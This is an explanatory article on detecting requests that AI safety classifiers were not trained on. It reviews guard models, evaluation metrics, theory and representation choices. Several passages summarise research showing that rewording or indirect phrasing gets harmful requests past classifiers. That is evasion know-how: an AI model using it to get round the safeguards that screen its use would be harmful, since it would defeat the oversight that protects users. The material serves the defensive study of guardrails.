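# Detecting user requests that an AI safety classifier was not trained to recognise

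## How safety classifiers fail on unfamiliar requests

A safety classifier, also called a guard model or guardrail, is a model that labels a request to an AI system, or a request together with the system's response, as safe or unsafe. Companies put one in front of a chatbot to stop harmful requests before the chatbot answers them. Developers train the classifier on a finite set of labelled examples, and users eventually send requests that resemble none of them. The classifier still labels these requests, often with high confidence and sometimes wrongly.

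Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a family of statistical methods for noticing such requests. These methods compare each new request with a reference set of examples that represent what is familiar. A request is in-distribution, or familiar, if it comes from the same source as the reference set, and out-of-distribution, or novel, if it does not.

### What a classifier takes in and puts out

Meta's Llama Guard (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of the kind of classifier now in common use. Its input has four parts: a numbered list of harm categories with guidelines for each, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the AI's, the conversation itself, and the required answer format. The model then writes "safe" or "unsafe". If it writes "unsafe", it adds a line listing the categories that the text violates. Its score is the probability of that first word.

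Inan and colleagues built their training data from prompts that the AI company Anthropic had collected. A Llama model wrote responses to them, and Meta's red team, staff who normally probe models for failures, labelled everything by hand. The 13,997 prompts and responses were spread unevenly across categories, with 3,915 prompts about criminal planning and 89 about suicide and self-harm. Inan and colleagues kept a quarter of the data for evaluation, so the classifier was trained on roughly 67 prompts about suicide and self-harm.

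Later developers used far more data. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning models, lists 86,759 training examples for the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard and 1.19 million for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Even datasets of this size cannot cover every request a user might make.

A classifier with two labels has no way to abstain. In the simplest version it computes one number for each label, *u* for unsafe and *s* for safe, and turns the pair into a probability:

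p(unsafe) = e^u / (e^u + e^s)

The classifier gives every request a score for "unsafe" (*u*) and a score for "safe" (*s*), then converts them into two probabilities that add up to 1. These probabilities depend only on the difference between *u* and *s*. If *s* is larger by 5, the probability of "unsafe" is 0.7%, whether the training set held a thousand similar requests or none. A third label doesn't necessarily help. Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label, but according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), its strict mode treats these requests as unsafe and its loose mode treats them as safe, so every request is still classified as one or the other. The label also means that people might disagree about the harm, not that the request is unfamiliar.

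Safety classifiers can give confident verdicts on unfamiliar requests, rather than verdicts near 50%. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the training objective. They argue that any rule separating the safe training examples from the unsafe ones satisfies it, even a rule about a single alarming phrase, so the model doesn't have to account for the rest of the text. One symptom is that WildGuard correctly passes only 77% of a set of harmless prompts with dangerous-looking words, such as "how to kill a mosquito". Another is poor calibration, a mismatch between confidence and accuracy. On seven benchmarks, the average gap was about 14 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and 9.5 for Llama Guard 3. Lek and colleagues are promoting a rival design, so their diagnosis warrants a little caution.

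Independent evidence comes from a related task, detecting instructions hidden in documents and other outside text. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three such detectors on new kinds of data. They missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, but their average confidence in the wrong "safe" verdict was always between 0.99 and 1.00.

### Representations, scores and thresholds

Before a model can score a text, it has to turn the text into a representation, a list of numbers that encodes it. The list can come from one of the classifier's hidden layers or from an embedding model, a separate model that gives similar texts similar numbers. Real representations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, none with a simple meaning. Suppose instead that there are only two, and that the first rises with violent wording and the second with technical jargon.

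Four safe training requests are at (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2), so their centre is (1.5, 1.5). Four unsafe ones are at (7, 1), (7, 2), (8, 1) and (8, 2), so their centre is (7.5, 1.5). A classifier can separate the two groups perfectly using only the first number, by labelling requests above 4.5 unsafe and those below it safe. The 4.5 is a threshold, the cut-off at which a score changes what happens to the request.

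Consider a new request at (1.5, 6.5), full of jargon that none of the eight training requests contained. Its first number equals that of the average safe request, so the classifier labels both safe with equal confidence. A novelty score is a number meant to rise as a request becomes less like the reference set. The simplest such score is the distance to the nearer centre, which is 5 for this request. No training request lies more than 0.71 from its own centre, so a threshold of 1 flags the new request and passes all eight training requests.

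This works only because the representation kept the second number, which measures jargon. The labels never depended on jargon, so training on them did not require the model to preserve this number. If the representation held only the first number, the new request would be at 1.5, the same point as the safe centre, and no threshold could detect it because its distance would be 0. Any method that looks for novelty in a safety classifier's own representation can fail this way, because training may have discarded the feature that makes a request unfamiliar.

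### Two questions and four cases

So there are two questions to ask about a request. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, whose MOOD benchmark tests classifiers and novelty detectors together, phrase them as "is this safe?" and "is this something I've seen before?" The answer to one doesn't settle the other. Take an imaginary classifier that learned from everyday English conversation, with harmful examples about violence, drugs and burglary:

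| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | "How long should I boil an egg?" | "How do I get into my neighbour's flat while she's away?" |
| Novel | "What does this knitting pattern make: k2, p2, yo, k2tog?" | "Write thirty reviews by invented diners who got food poisoning at the café next door." |

Both the classifier and a novelty detector should handle the egg request correctly. The classifier should flag the burglary request, but a novelty detector should not, because the reference set contains many requests like it. This alone rules out replacing the classifier with a novelty detector. The knitting pattern request is an example of benign novelty, meaning it is harmless but unlike the reference set. A good novelty detector will correctly flag it as unfamiliar, and someone then has to deal with a false alarm.

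The café reviews are the case that the classifier is likely to miss on its own. Their wording contains no violence, drugs or burglary, and no training example labels this sort of deception "unsafe".

Classifiers sometimes generalise to harms that were missing from their training, so one can say at most that they are likely to fail on unfamiliar requests. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers removed whole risk topics from a classifier's training data and then tested it on them. On three of the four topics, it did about as well as a classifier trained on the full data, but on the fourth, copyright violations, accuracy fell to 62.2%. Perhaps requests that break copyright look more like ordinary requests for text than most harmful requests do, though the experiment doesn't establish that.

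The choice of classifier also matters. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compares several on harmful medical queries, a specialised area that a general training set might cover badly. OpenAI's moderation service blocked 46% of them, while the small versions of Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98%. However, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma also wrongly blocked 6.4% and 1.3% of the harmless clinical queries, respectively, while OpenAI's service blocked almost none. The paper infers from the results, without inspecting the training data, that OpenAI's service missed so many harmful queries because of gaps in that data.

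### Counting hits and false alarms

Comparisons like these need fixed measures. For example, a classifier might score ten requests by how unsafe they are. The four harmful requests score 0.95, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40, and the six harmless ones score 0.75, 0.45, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02. The harmful requests are the target class, which the classifier is supposed to flag.

- *Recall* is the share of targets that the classifier flags. With the threshold at 0.5 it flags three of the four, so recall is 75%.
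- The *false-positive rate* is the share of requests that should pass but get flagged. At the same threshold that is one of the six harmless requests, or 17%.
- *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen target scores above a randomly chosen ordinary request. Four targets and six ordinary requests make 24 pairs, and the target has the higher score in 21 of them, so AUROC is 0.875. Guessing would give 0.5.
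- *FPR@95* is the false-positive rate at the threshold that gives 95% recall. With only four targets, 95% recall means catching all four. The threshold has to come down to 0.40, where two of the six harmless requests also get flagged, so FPR@95 is 33%.

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing methods but a poor guide to what a deployed classifier will catch. If the operator of this classifier can't tolerate any false alarms, the threshold has to be set above 0.75, which lowers recall to two out of four but leaves AUROC at 0.875.

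The meaning of recall also depends on which class counts as the target. People who test a novelty detector usually count every novel request as a target, harmful or not, so flagging the knitting pattern would count as a success. High recall on novel requests is therefore weak evidence of how many harmful requests the detector finds.

### How far recall falls

Before building a guardrail that updates itself on novel requests, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested in *AdaptiveGuard* whether an existing classifier could still block harmful prompts after they were rewritten. LlamaGuard-8B blocked 72 of 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts from Aegis, a public safety dataset. The researchers then rewrote all 100 in three different ways, each of which kept the harmful intent but changed the form. LlamaGuard-8B blocked 50 of the first rewritten set, 20 of the second and 12 of the third.

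With 100 prompts, the margin of error on a figure like 72% is about 9 points either way, so chance can't explain a fall to 12%. But Yang and colleagues give no false-positive rate for the test. They call the rewritten prompts unseen because guardrails generally learn from ordinary prose, but they don't report searching the training data to check. Unfamiliarity also can't explain every miss, since the classifier missed 28 prompts in their plain form, a form they describe as in line with its training. The test also covered only one, older classifier, identified in the paper's later experiments as Llama Guard 3, from 2024.

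Newer classifiers show the same weakness. Young (2025) tested ten of them in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* and found that all ten did worse on 145 newly written prompts than on public ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points, while Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. However, the new prompts may simply have been harder.

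A larger and better-controlled test deals with that worry by comparing each request with itself. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, took 647 harmful requests and prepared versions that ask for the same thing more or less bluntly. Karne also set every classifier's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real conversations, which puts all of them on the same false-positive rate. These are the shares of the 647 that each classifier flagged, with the AUROC for the indirect versions:

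| Classifier | Flagged, blunt wording | Flagged, indirect wording | AUROC, indirect wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 15% | 0.70 |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 40% | 0.85 |
| WildGuard | 99% | 54% | 0.96 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | 76% | 59% | 0.86 |

WildGuard's row shows the same problem as the ten-request example, but at a real scale. At a false-positive rate that an operator might accept, the classifier misses nearly half of the harmful requests, even though its AUROC of 0.96 looks excellent.

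Most of these misses matter, because an indirect request can still get a harmful answer. Karne tested whether indirect requests are milder, and therefore correct to let through, using answers from Google's chatbot Gemma-4-31B-IT. The chatbot refused 344 requests in blunt wording but answered them in a softer one. For 297 of these, two independent graders both rated at least one answer harmful, judged against the original request.

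Karne also looked for the cause inside Qwen3Guard by measuring the average difference in its internal activations between blunt and indirect versions of a request, then adding that difference to its activations while leaving the text unchanged. Among the indirect requests that the chatbot had answered, the share flagged rose from 26% to 100%. When Karne computed the difference from harmless requests only, the share still reached 96%. The classifier seems to have learned to treat bluntness as a sign of harm, the sort of shortcut that Lek and colleagues describe. However, Karne tested only one classifier and calls the result consistent with that explanation, not proof of it.

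These results don't prove that the indirect requests were novel, because Karne varied the wording without checking whether the classifiers' training data contained similar wording. A classifier can also fail on a familiar kind of request, and a novelty score would not help in that case.

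## Decide what counts as novel

A request is novel only relative to some reference set. The knitting pattern from the previous section is novel to a classifier trained on everyday conversation, but not to one trained on a craft forum. So whoever builds a detector first has to decide which requests it should treat as familiar.

### Three reference sets, four requests

The choice matters even when the training data stay the same. The operator of the imaginary classifier could use all of its training data as the reference set, or only the safe requests. A third option is to sort the examples into clusters, one for each category of harm in the policy and one for safe requests. An ideal detector would give these verdicts:

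| Request | Everything in training | Safe requests only | One cluster per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling an egg | Familiar | Familiar | Familiar (safe) |
| Getting into the neighbour's flat | Familiar | Novel | Familiar (burglary) |
| Knitting pattern | Novel | Novel | Novel |
| Fake café reviews | Novel | Novel | Novel |

Under the first choice, the burglary request is familiar because the training data contain many like it. A "novel" verdict then means the classifier may be unreliable for that request. Under the second choice, the burglary request is novel because no safe request resembles it. "Novel" then covers known harms as well as unknown ones, so the detector partly duplicates the classifier. This overlap can be useful because classifiers also miss harms that were in their training data.

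The third choice agrees with the first on all four requests, but it also names the nearest category and treats the space between categories differently. In the earlier two-number example, the safe requests centred on (1.5, 1.5) and the unsafe ones on (7.5, 1.5). A new request at (4.5, 1.5) would be halfway between them. If the detector treats all eight training requests as one group, their centre is also (4.5, 1.5), so the new request is at distance 0. It then looks more familiar than any of the training requests, which are all at least 2.5 away. If the detector measures from the centre of the nearest cluster instead, the distance is 3, well above the threshold of 1.

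None of the three choices separates the knitting pattern from the café reviews, because both are unlike anything in the training data. Telling them apart requires a judgement about harm.

An operator might also want to use the policy as the reference, so that anything it covers counts as familiar. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, explain why this differs from using the training data, with the example of a traffic-sign detector for cars sold in Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the detector was designed for, while a rare European sign is inside them, but the model may not have learned it from the few training images that show it. Similarly, Llama Guard's policy covers suicide and self-harm, but very few of its training prompts do, so a request on that subject can fall within the policy and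 still be unlike anything the classifier learned from.

### Four related questions

Several research fields study unfamiliar inputs, and their names overlap. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey that draws mainly on work with images, set out how they differ. Applied to requests, the fields ask these questions:

- *Anomaly detection*: does this request deviate from what we have defined as normal? Everything normal counts as one group, however varied it is.
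- *One-class classification*: does this request belong to the one class we have examples of? A detector that learns from safe requests alone is built to answer this.
- *Open-set recognition*: which known category does this request belong to, or does it belong to none of them? This fits the reference set with one cluster per category.
- *OOD detection*: does this request come from a different source than the training data?

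Yang and colleagues regard open-set recognition and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as largely the same problem, tested differently. Open-set researchers usually hold out some classes of a dataset and treat them as unknown, while OOD researchers take their unknown examples from other datasets.

Anomaly detection differs from out-of-distribution (OOD) detection because an anomaly can come from the training distribution itself, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. For example, a question about how long to boil an ostrich egg is odd, but it may come from the same users and the same kind of conversation as the training requests. Requests from a new source can also look ordinary. A distance score measures how unusual a request looks, which is only indirect evidence of where it came from.

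### New content and new form

A request can be novel in content or in form. A semantic shift is a change in content, such as the café reviews, which involve a kind of harm absent from training. A covariate shift is a change in form that leaves the correct label unchanged, such as translating the burglary request into Welsh or writing it as computer code. Formally, a covariate shift changes p(x), the distribution of requests, but not p(y | x), the probability of each label given the request.

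The usual definition of semantic shift is hard to apply to safety classifiers. The survey by Yang and colleagues defines it by labels, so an input is novel if its correct label did not exist in training. But the correct label for the café reviews is "unsafe", which the classifier already has. Under a strict reading, no input to a classifier with only two labels can count as a semantic shift, however strange the harm. The definition becomes useful again if the labels are categories of harm, or if "semantic" refers to what the user wants, as it does here.

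How novel texts differ from familiar ones affects which detectors work. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) compared two detectors on pairs of English datasets. One treated low classifier confidence as a sign of novelty, while the other used a language model to measure how predictable the text was. When the novel texts were news stories from unseen categories, the confidence detector did better, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.60. When the familiar texts were film reviews and the novel ones were reviews of businesses, the predictability detector did better, with 0.99 against 0.58.

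Confidence can fail here for the same reason that the toy classifier ignored jargon. Arora and colleagues show that features unrelated to the label cancel out of p(y | x).

Confidence did poorly at detecting the business reviews partly because the classifier labelled them with 94.4% accuracy, slightly higher than its accuracy on the film reviews. A detector that flagged every business review would have correctly identified novel inputs without helping the classifier. Some researchers therefore object to flagging covariate shifts at all and think classifiers should learn to handle them.

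The case for flagging reworded requests is stronger for safety classifiers, because rewriting alone got many harmful prompts past the classifier in the AdaptiveGuard test. Yang and colleagues offer a second definition that suits this situation, in which the inputs to detect are those that a model can't or shouldn't try to generalise to. The reference set then depends partly on what the classifier can do, which an operator has to find out by testing.

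Shifts also differ in size. A novel request that resembles the reference set is near-OOD, and one that doesn't, such as the knitting pattern, is far-OOD. "How do I get into my neighbour's email while she's away?" is near-OOD for the imaginary classifier because it shares most of its words with the burglary request but concerns a harm that was absent from training. Near-OOD requests are harder to detect, and they may be more important, since people trying to get past a filter have a reason to make their requests look ordinary.

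### Out-of-scope queries

Developers of task-oriented assistants faced a simpler version of this problem before chatbots became common. An assistant for banking or travel can carry out a fixed list of tasks, called intents, and users inevitably ask for things that aren't on it. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test of how well systems recognise such requests, now known as CLINC150.

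"An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction" describes a dataset for which paid crowd workers wrote 150 queries for each of 150 intents, such as moving money between accounts or asking for a joke. The dataset also includes 1,200 out-of-scope queries. Some were mistakes that workers had written for one of the intents but that matched none. Others came from prompts meant to produce out-of-scope queries, though only about 69% of the results were out of scope. Experts had to check which queries were out of scope, even with a written list of the 150 intents.

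The novel examples in earlier tests usually came from a different dataset or a few held-back classes, which made them easy to tell apart from the familiar ones. Larson and colleagues' out-of-scope queries, such as "how are my sports teams doing", resemble the in-scope ones in style and often in topic.

The classifiers handled the listed intents well but detected out-of-scope queries poorly. With an added "out-of-scope" class, the language model BERT identified the correct intent for 96.9% of in-scope queries but caught only 40.3% of out-of-scope ones. Rejecting queries on which BERT had low confidence raised the share caught to 52.3%, with in-scope accuracy at 96.2%. Wrongly rejecting an in-scope query counts as an error, so the false-positive rate was at most 3.8%. The highest share of out-of-scope queries caught in any experiment was 66%, by the assistant-building platform Rasa after training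 on 250 out-of-scope examples.

These models date from 2019 or earlier, so the figures are an early baseline rather than an estimate of what a current model would score. The task was also easier in one respect than detecting novel requests to a safety classifier, because the developers could list every intent, whereas nobody can list every kind of safe request. A false alarm also did little harm, since the assistant would just ask the user to try again.

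### What no detector can guarantee

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that better models and more data cannot solve the problem without some restriction on what the novel inputs can be. In their set-up, a detector learns only from familiar examples and then receives a mixture of familiar and novel inputs in unknown proportions. Detection is "learnable" if a single training method gets ever closer to the best available rule as the number of familiar examples grows, for every combination of familiar and novel sources under consideration.

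The first obstacle is overlap. Suppose that 20% of familiar requests and 50% of novel ones are short greetings that look exactly alike, and that all other requests are easy to tell apart. The detector has to pass the greetings or flag them:

- If 1% of all requests are novel, passing the greetings causes errors on 0.5% of requests, and flagging them causes errors on 19.8%.
- If 90% are novel, passing them causes errors on 45%, and flagging them causes errors on 2%.

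The best rule therefore depends on how common novel requests are. The training data contain only familiar requests and are identical in both cases, so no training method can produce the best rule in both. Fang and colleagues show that this kind of overlap makes detection unlearnable if nothing limits the possible sources. Their 2024 extension, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proves similar results for AUROC, so using a measure that doesn't need a threshold doesn't avoid the problem.

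Fang and colleagues prove that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and novel sources never produce the same input. Their proof assumes that the model can express only a limited variety of rules (its VC dimension is finite), that every input has at least one rule that would flag it as novel, and that there is no upper limit on how many inputs a rule can pass as familiar. The first assumption holds for standard neural networks, and in ordinary classification it normally guarantees that learning is possible.

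*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthened this result by dropping the limit on the variety of rules. Garov and Chaudhuri explain that any finite set of examples is compatible with infinitely many pairs of sources, and a detector that guards against all of them has to reject too many familiar inputs. They also show that if a share α of inputs is novel, no method can guarantee an error rate below α(1 − α). When 10% of requests are novel, that limit is 9%, compared with an error rate of 10% from passing every request with no detector.

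Detection becomes possible when novel inputs are restricted in some way. Suppose we know that every novel request lies more than 2 units from anything the familiar source can produce. The detector can then pass whatever lies within 2 units of a training example and flag the rest. It will never pass a novel request, and its false alarms become rarer as more training examples fill in the familiar region. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that this works for a known gap of any size. If the familiar region also has a known maximum size, they can say in advance how many training examples are enough. They also find that near-OOD detection is possible without a gap if the familiar and novel sources don't overlap and the density of one of them changes smoothly, with a known limit on how abruptly it can change.

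Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is possible for suitably large networks if the sources don't overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite. Text with a length limit meets the second condition, but the result is of little practical help because the guarantee applies only as the training set grows without limit. With 100,000 possible word pieces and a limit of 1,000 per request, there are about 10^5000 possible requests, and no training set could cover a meaningful fraction of them.

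These theorems are about the worst case, so they don't imply that detectors fail on real requests. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing methods may work because real data and benchmarks happen to have helpful properties, such as a gap. A safety classifier can rely on this less than most systems, because some of its users are trying to close the gap. The representation must also preserve the gap, because that is where the detector measures distance.

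## Choose a representation, given that training labels shape it

An operator who already runs a safety classifier can use a hidden layer that the classifier computes for every request as the representation. But training on labels may have stripped that layer of the feature that makes a request unfamiliar, as in the earlier example with jargon.

A toy case illustrates this failure. Each request has a harm feature *h*, which is 0 or 1, and a topic feature *t*, which measures how far the topic is from everyday life. All the training requests are about everyday life, so *t* is always 0. The classifier can predict every label from *h*, so it learns the representation z = h. A new request with h = 0 and t = 10 is 10 units from the nearest training request in the original features, but its distance in z is 0, so no formula applied to z can distinguish it from training requests with h = 0.

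This request is harmless, but the classifier and the detector would both miss a new kind of harm that *h* doesn't measure, such as the fake café reviews.

### What training discards

Whether a classifier ends up with z = h depends on more than the labels. Suppose z is a weighted sum, z = a·h + b·t. Because *t* is 0 in every training example, *b* never affects a prediction during training, so reducing the training error leaves *b* at its initial value. Developers often add weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and the best value is then b = 0. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) analyse the penalised case for linear models in *Beyond the Class Subspace*. They find that the best representation can ignore every direction unrelated to the label, so an input that is new only in such a direction gets the same representation as a familiar one.

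The same group had already proved a more general result. The theorem by Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, rests on these assumptions:

- An input x consists of class features x_y, which determine its label, and domain features x_d, which show what kind of input it is. The two are statistically independent.
- All the training examples come from a single domain. They might all be X-rays, for example.
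- The representation z keeps everything in x that helps to predict the label y.
- Among the representations that do so, training finds one that minimises the information-bottleneck loss, L = I(x; z) − β·I(z; y).

I is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. The loss rises with the information z retains about the input and falls with the information z provides about the label, and β sets the relative weight of the two. The theorem's conclusion is that I(x_d; z) = 0, which means z contains no information about the domain features. Yang and colleagues call this domain feature collapse. When every training image is an X-ray, knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help to tell one disease from another, so retaining that information only increases the loss.

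The toy case shows how the proof works if *t* varies a little. Suppose that half the training requests are harmful, that *t* is 0 or 1 with equal probability regardless of harm, and that β = 2. These are the losses for three possible representations:

| Representation | Bits kept about the input | Bits about the label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h* only | 1 | 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| *h* and *t* | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
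| *t* only | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

Keeping *t* adds a bit to the loss without improving label prediction. In general, representations that preserve the label information differ in loss only by how much other information they contain, so the one with the lowest loss contains nothing about the domain.

This conclusion alone doesn't show that a detector will fail. Mutual information is an average over a distribution, here that of the training data. If *t* is always 0 in training, then z = h and z = (h, t) both carry zero bits about *t*, but the new request can be detected only from z = (h, t). So the theorem shows that training doesn't encourage a network to keep domain features, but not how the network will respond to values absent from the training data.

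The independence assumption also fits safety classifiers imperfectly. A request about explosives is more likely to be harmful than one about knitting, so keeping some information about topics helps a safety classifier predict its labels, though it needs only as much as the labels require. The theorem applies better to language. If every training request is in English, language carries no information about the label, and a classifier could lose the ability to distinguish English from Welsh without making more training errors.

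Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real networks rarely compress this far, so they also consider the case where z keeps a little of x_d. They use Fano's inequality, which sets a minimum error rate for guessing one variable from another. Suppose half of all inputs are familiar and half come from a new domain. If z carries 0.5 bits of information about which kind an input is, any detector that relies on z will be wrong at least 11% of the time. At 0.1 bits the minimum is about 32%, and at 0 bits it is 50%, which is chance.

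The inequality implies that if a detector works well, its representation must contain the information. Poor performance doesn't show that the information is missing, because the detector may be using it poorly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and state that they never measured I(x_d; z) directly or showed it to be zero in their experiments.

### Neural collapse

Researchers who look at the geometry of hidden layers have found a related kind of compression, called neural collapse. It appears in the last hidden layer of many classifiers late in training. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, summarise its four parts:

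- Examples with the same label converge on a single point, the mean of their class.
- The class means move apart until they are all equally distant from one another.
- The classifier's weights line up with the class means.
- Classifying an example comes down to finding the nearest class mean.

The means of *C* classes span only *C* − 1 directions. A fully collapsed classifier with two labels would therefore place every training request at one of two points. Even if its hidden layer had thousands of numbers, they would vary only along the line between those points.

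Researchers disagree about how often networks collapse this completely. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that collapse often occurs on training examples but not on test examples, which makes it mainly an optimisation phenomenon. Yang and colleagues measured it on eight image datasets using the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions in which a representation varies. Their hidden layer had 2,048 numbers, but on six of the datasets the effective rank was close to the number of classes. On the other two, it was about 62 times the number of classes for photographs of rocks and 13 times for photographs of household waste. They attribute the difference to variety within each class. If images with the same label look very different, the network can't squeeze their representations together without losing cues it needs for classification.

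If that explanation is right, safety classifiers should collapse less than most, because the single label "unsafe" covers burglary, drug-making and fraud. But novelty can still be hard to detect. In the same group's 2025 experiments, the rock photographs were among the hardest datasets for almost every detector, even though the representation still varied in many directions.

A detector can sometimes use a feature even when the classifier has shrunk it almost to nothing. Suppose the classifier keeps 1% of the topic feature, so that *z* = (*h*, 0.01*t*), and that *t* typically varies by about 1 in training. The new request with *t* = 10 is then 0.1 away from the safe requests, much less than the distance of 1 between safe and unsafe ones. But Mahalanobis distance scales each direction by how much the reference set varies in it, which is about 0.01 for the compressed feature. The scaled distance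 is therefore 0.1/0.01 = 10, the same as before the compression.

This fix is limited in practice. Dividing by a variation close to zero is numerically unstable, so developers usually add a small constant to the variance in every direction. With a constant of 0.01, the distance in the example falls from 10 to about 1, which is no longer unusual. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that if neither familiar nor novel inputs extend much outside the directions that separate the classes, the constant caps how much Mahalanobis distance can amplify what remains outside those directions.

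Researchers also disagree about whether collapse is bad for detection. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite an experiment by Harun and colleagues, who controlled the degree of collapse during training and found that more collapse helped detection but hurt accuracy on shifted data. But Ray (2026) reports in *Don't Collapse Your Features* that a training penalty that pulls each class into a tighter cluster lowered the average AUROC for novel images from 0.948 to 0.937. The difference is small and comes from one set of familiar images, and Ray's detector included a component trained on examples of two of the three kinds of novel input in the test.

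The results may disagree because different scores work best with different geometry. Across several image datasets and network types, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that scores based on class means and decision boundaries did better on more collapsed representations, while other families of scores did better on less collapsed ones. They used eight measurements of collapse, taken on training data alone, to predict a shortlist of good detectors for a new network. On average, the gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best available one was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest fixed choice. This comparison somewhat favours the shortlist, because it counts only the best detector on the list, and an operator would still have to pick one.

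### Why more data of the same kind doesn't help

Li and colleagues object to looking for novelty in features learned from labels at all, because such features can show only how unusual an input looks, not where it came from. They argue that improving the distance formula cannot fix this, because a network can learn to tell cats from dogs without learning what distinguishes either from an aeroplane.

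In their simplest demonstration, they trained a small image network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had never required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped heavily. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Detection errors could come from the distance formula or from the features, so Li and colleagues separated the two possibilities. For each of four networks trained on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that used the network's features for both familiar and novel images. No real detector has that information about novel images. On held-out images from the harder novel datasets, even the oracle couldn't fully separate novel from familiar, and Li and colleagues treat the remaining error as irreducible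 for any method that uses those features. This slightly overstates the result, because the oracle was limited to a flat boundary and a curved one might have worked better. Still, a detector trained without novel examples is unlikely to do better than one trained with them.

Most of the remaining error came from features that were present but irrelevant. A distance adds up differences in all directions, so noise from hundreds of uninformative directions can hide the differences in a few informative ones. Li and colleagues used the novel images to choose how many of the main directions of variation to keep, then computed Mahalanobis distance in those directions alone. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average.

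However, the right directions depended on what was novel. For one of the networks, the 32 directions chosen using one novel dataset improved detection of that dataset but worsened detection of two others. An operator therefore can't choose directions using one convenient set of strange requests and rely on them for whatever arrives later. Fang and colleagues showed that, in theory, possible novelty must be restricted, and choosing which directions to measure imposes such a restriction in practice.

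Performance improved slowly as networks grew larger and their training broader. The largest network Li and colleagues tested was DINOv2, which Meta trained without labels on images from across the internet. Its oracle still had more than 5% error on the hardest dataset, and the best real detector did much worse than the oracle.

### The available choices

An operator can take the representation from a frozen general embedding model, the classifier's last hidden layer, its earlier layers, or two models in sequence. Most evidence comparing these options comes from images and older language models, and the results depend heavily on the kind of novelty.

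A *frozen general embedding* comes from a model that was never trained on the safety labels, so those labels can't have removed anything from it. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) tested this idea by comparing RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, with versions of it that were fine-tuned (trained further) to classify the familiar texts. When the familiar texts were internet newsgroup posts and the novel ones were sentence pairs from a reasoning test, the original model accepted none of the novel texts as familiar, at a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar ones. The best fine-tuned version accepted 24.8% of the novel texts. This was probably an easy test, because newsgroup posts and sentence pairs differ in format as well as content, but the fine-tuned versions still did worse on it.

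The result reversed when the novel texts came from the same domain as the familiar ones. Uppaal and colleagues divided a collection of news stories by category, treating some categories as familiar and the rest as novel. With Mahalanobis distance, the original model's AUROC was 0.550, barely above chance, while the fine-tuned model's was 0.877. Uppaal and colleagues attribute both results to how the models group texts. The original model places all news together, well away from other kinds of text. Fine-tuning separates the news into clusters by category, which makes a new category easier to detect, but texts from other domains then tend to fall between the clusters, where they are harder to detect.

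Much of the original model's poor performance came from the scoring formula rather than the representation. Its AUROC on the new categories rose from 0.550 to 0.816 when Uppaal and colleagues replaced Mahalanobis distance with the distance to nearby training examples. The fine-tuned model still did better, with 0.925.

The *classifier's last hidden layer* has the opposite strengths. It takes almost no extra computation to use, and it emphasises the distinctions the labels require. Yang and colleagues compared it with a frozen embedding on images from narrow domains, such as colon tissue slides, satellite photographs and pictures of food. They held back about a third of the classes in each dataset as novel examples from within the domain, and used unrelated images, such as handwritten digits, as novel examples from outside it.

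The table gives FPR@95 averaged over ten datasets, with novel images as the target. Lower is better, and random guessing would score 95%.

| Representation and score | New classes within the domain | Images from other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen embedding, nearest neighbours | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| Classifier's layer, nearest neighbours | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Classifier's layer, Mahalanobis distance | 59.9% | 16.2% |
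| Frozen embedding, then classifier's layer (nearest neighbours) | 64.3% | 2.5% |
| Frozen embedding, then classifier's layer (Mahalanobis distance) | 60.0% | 11.8% |

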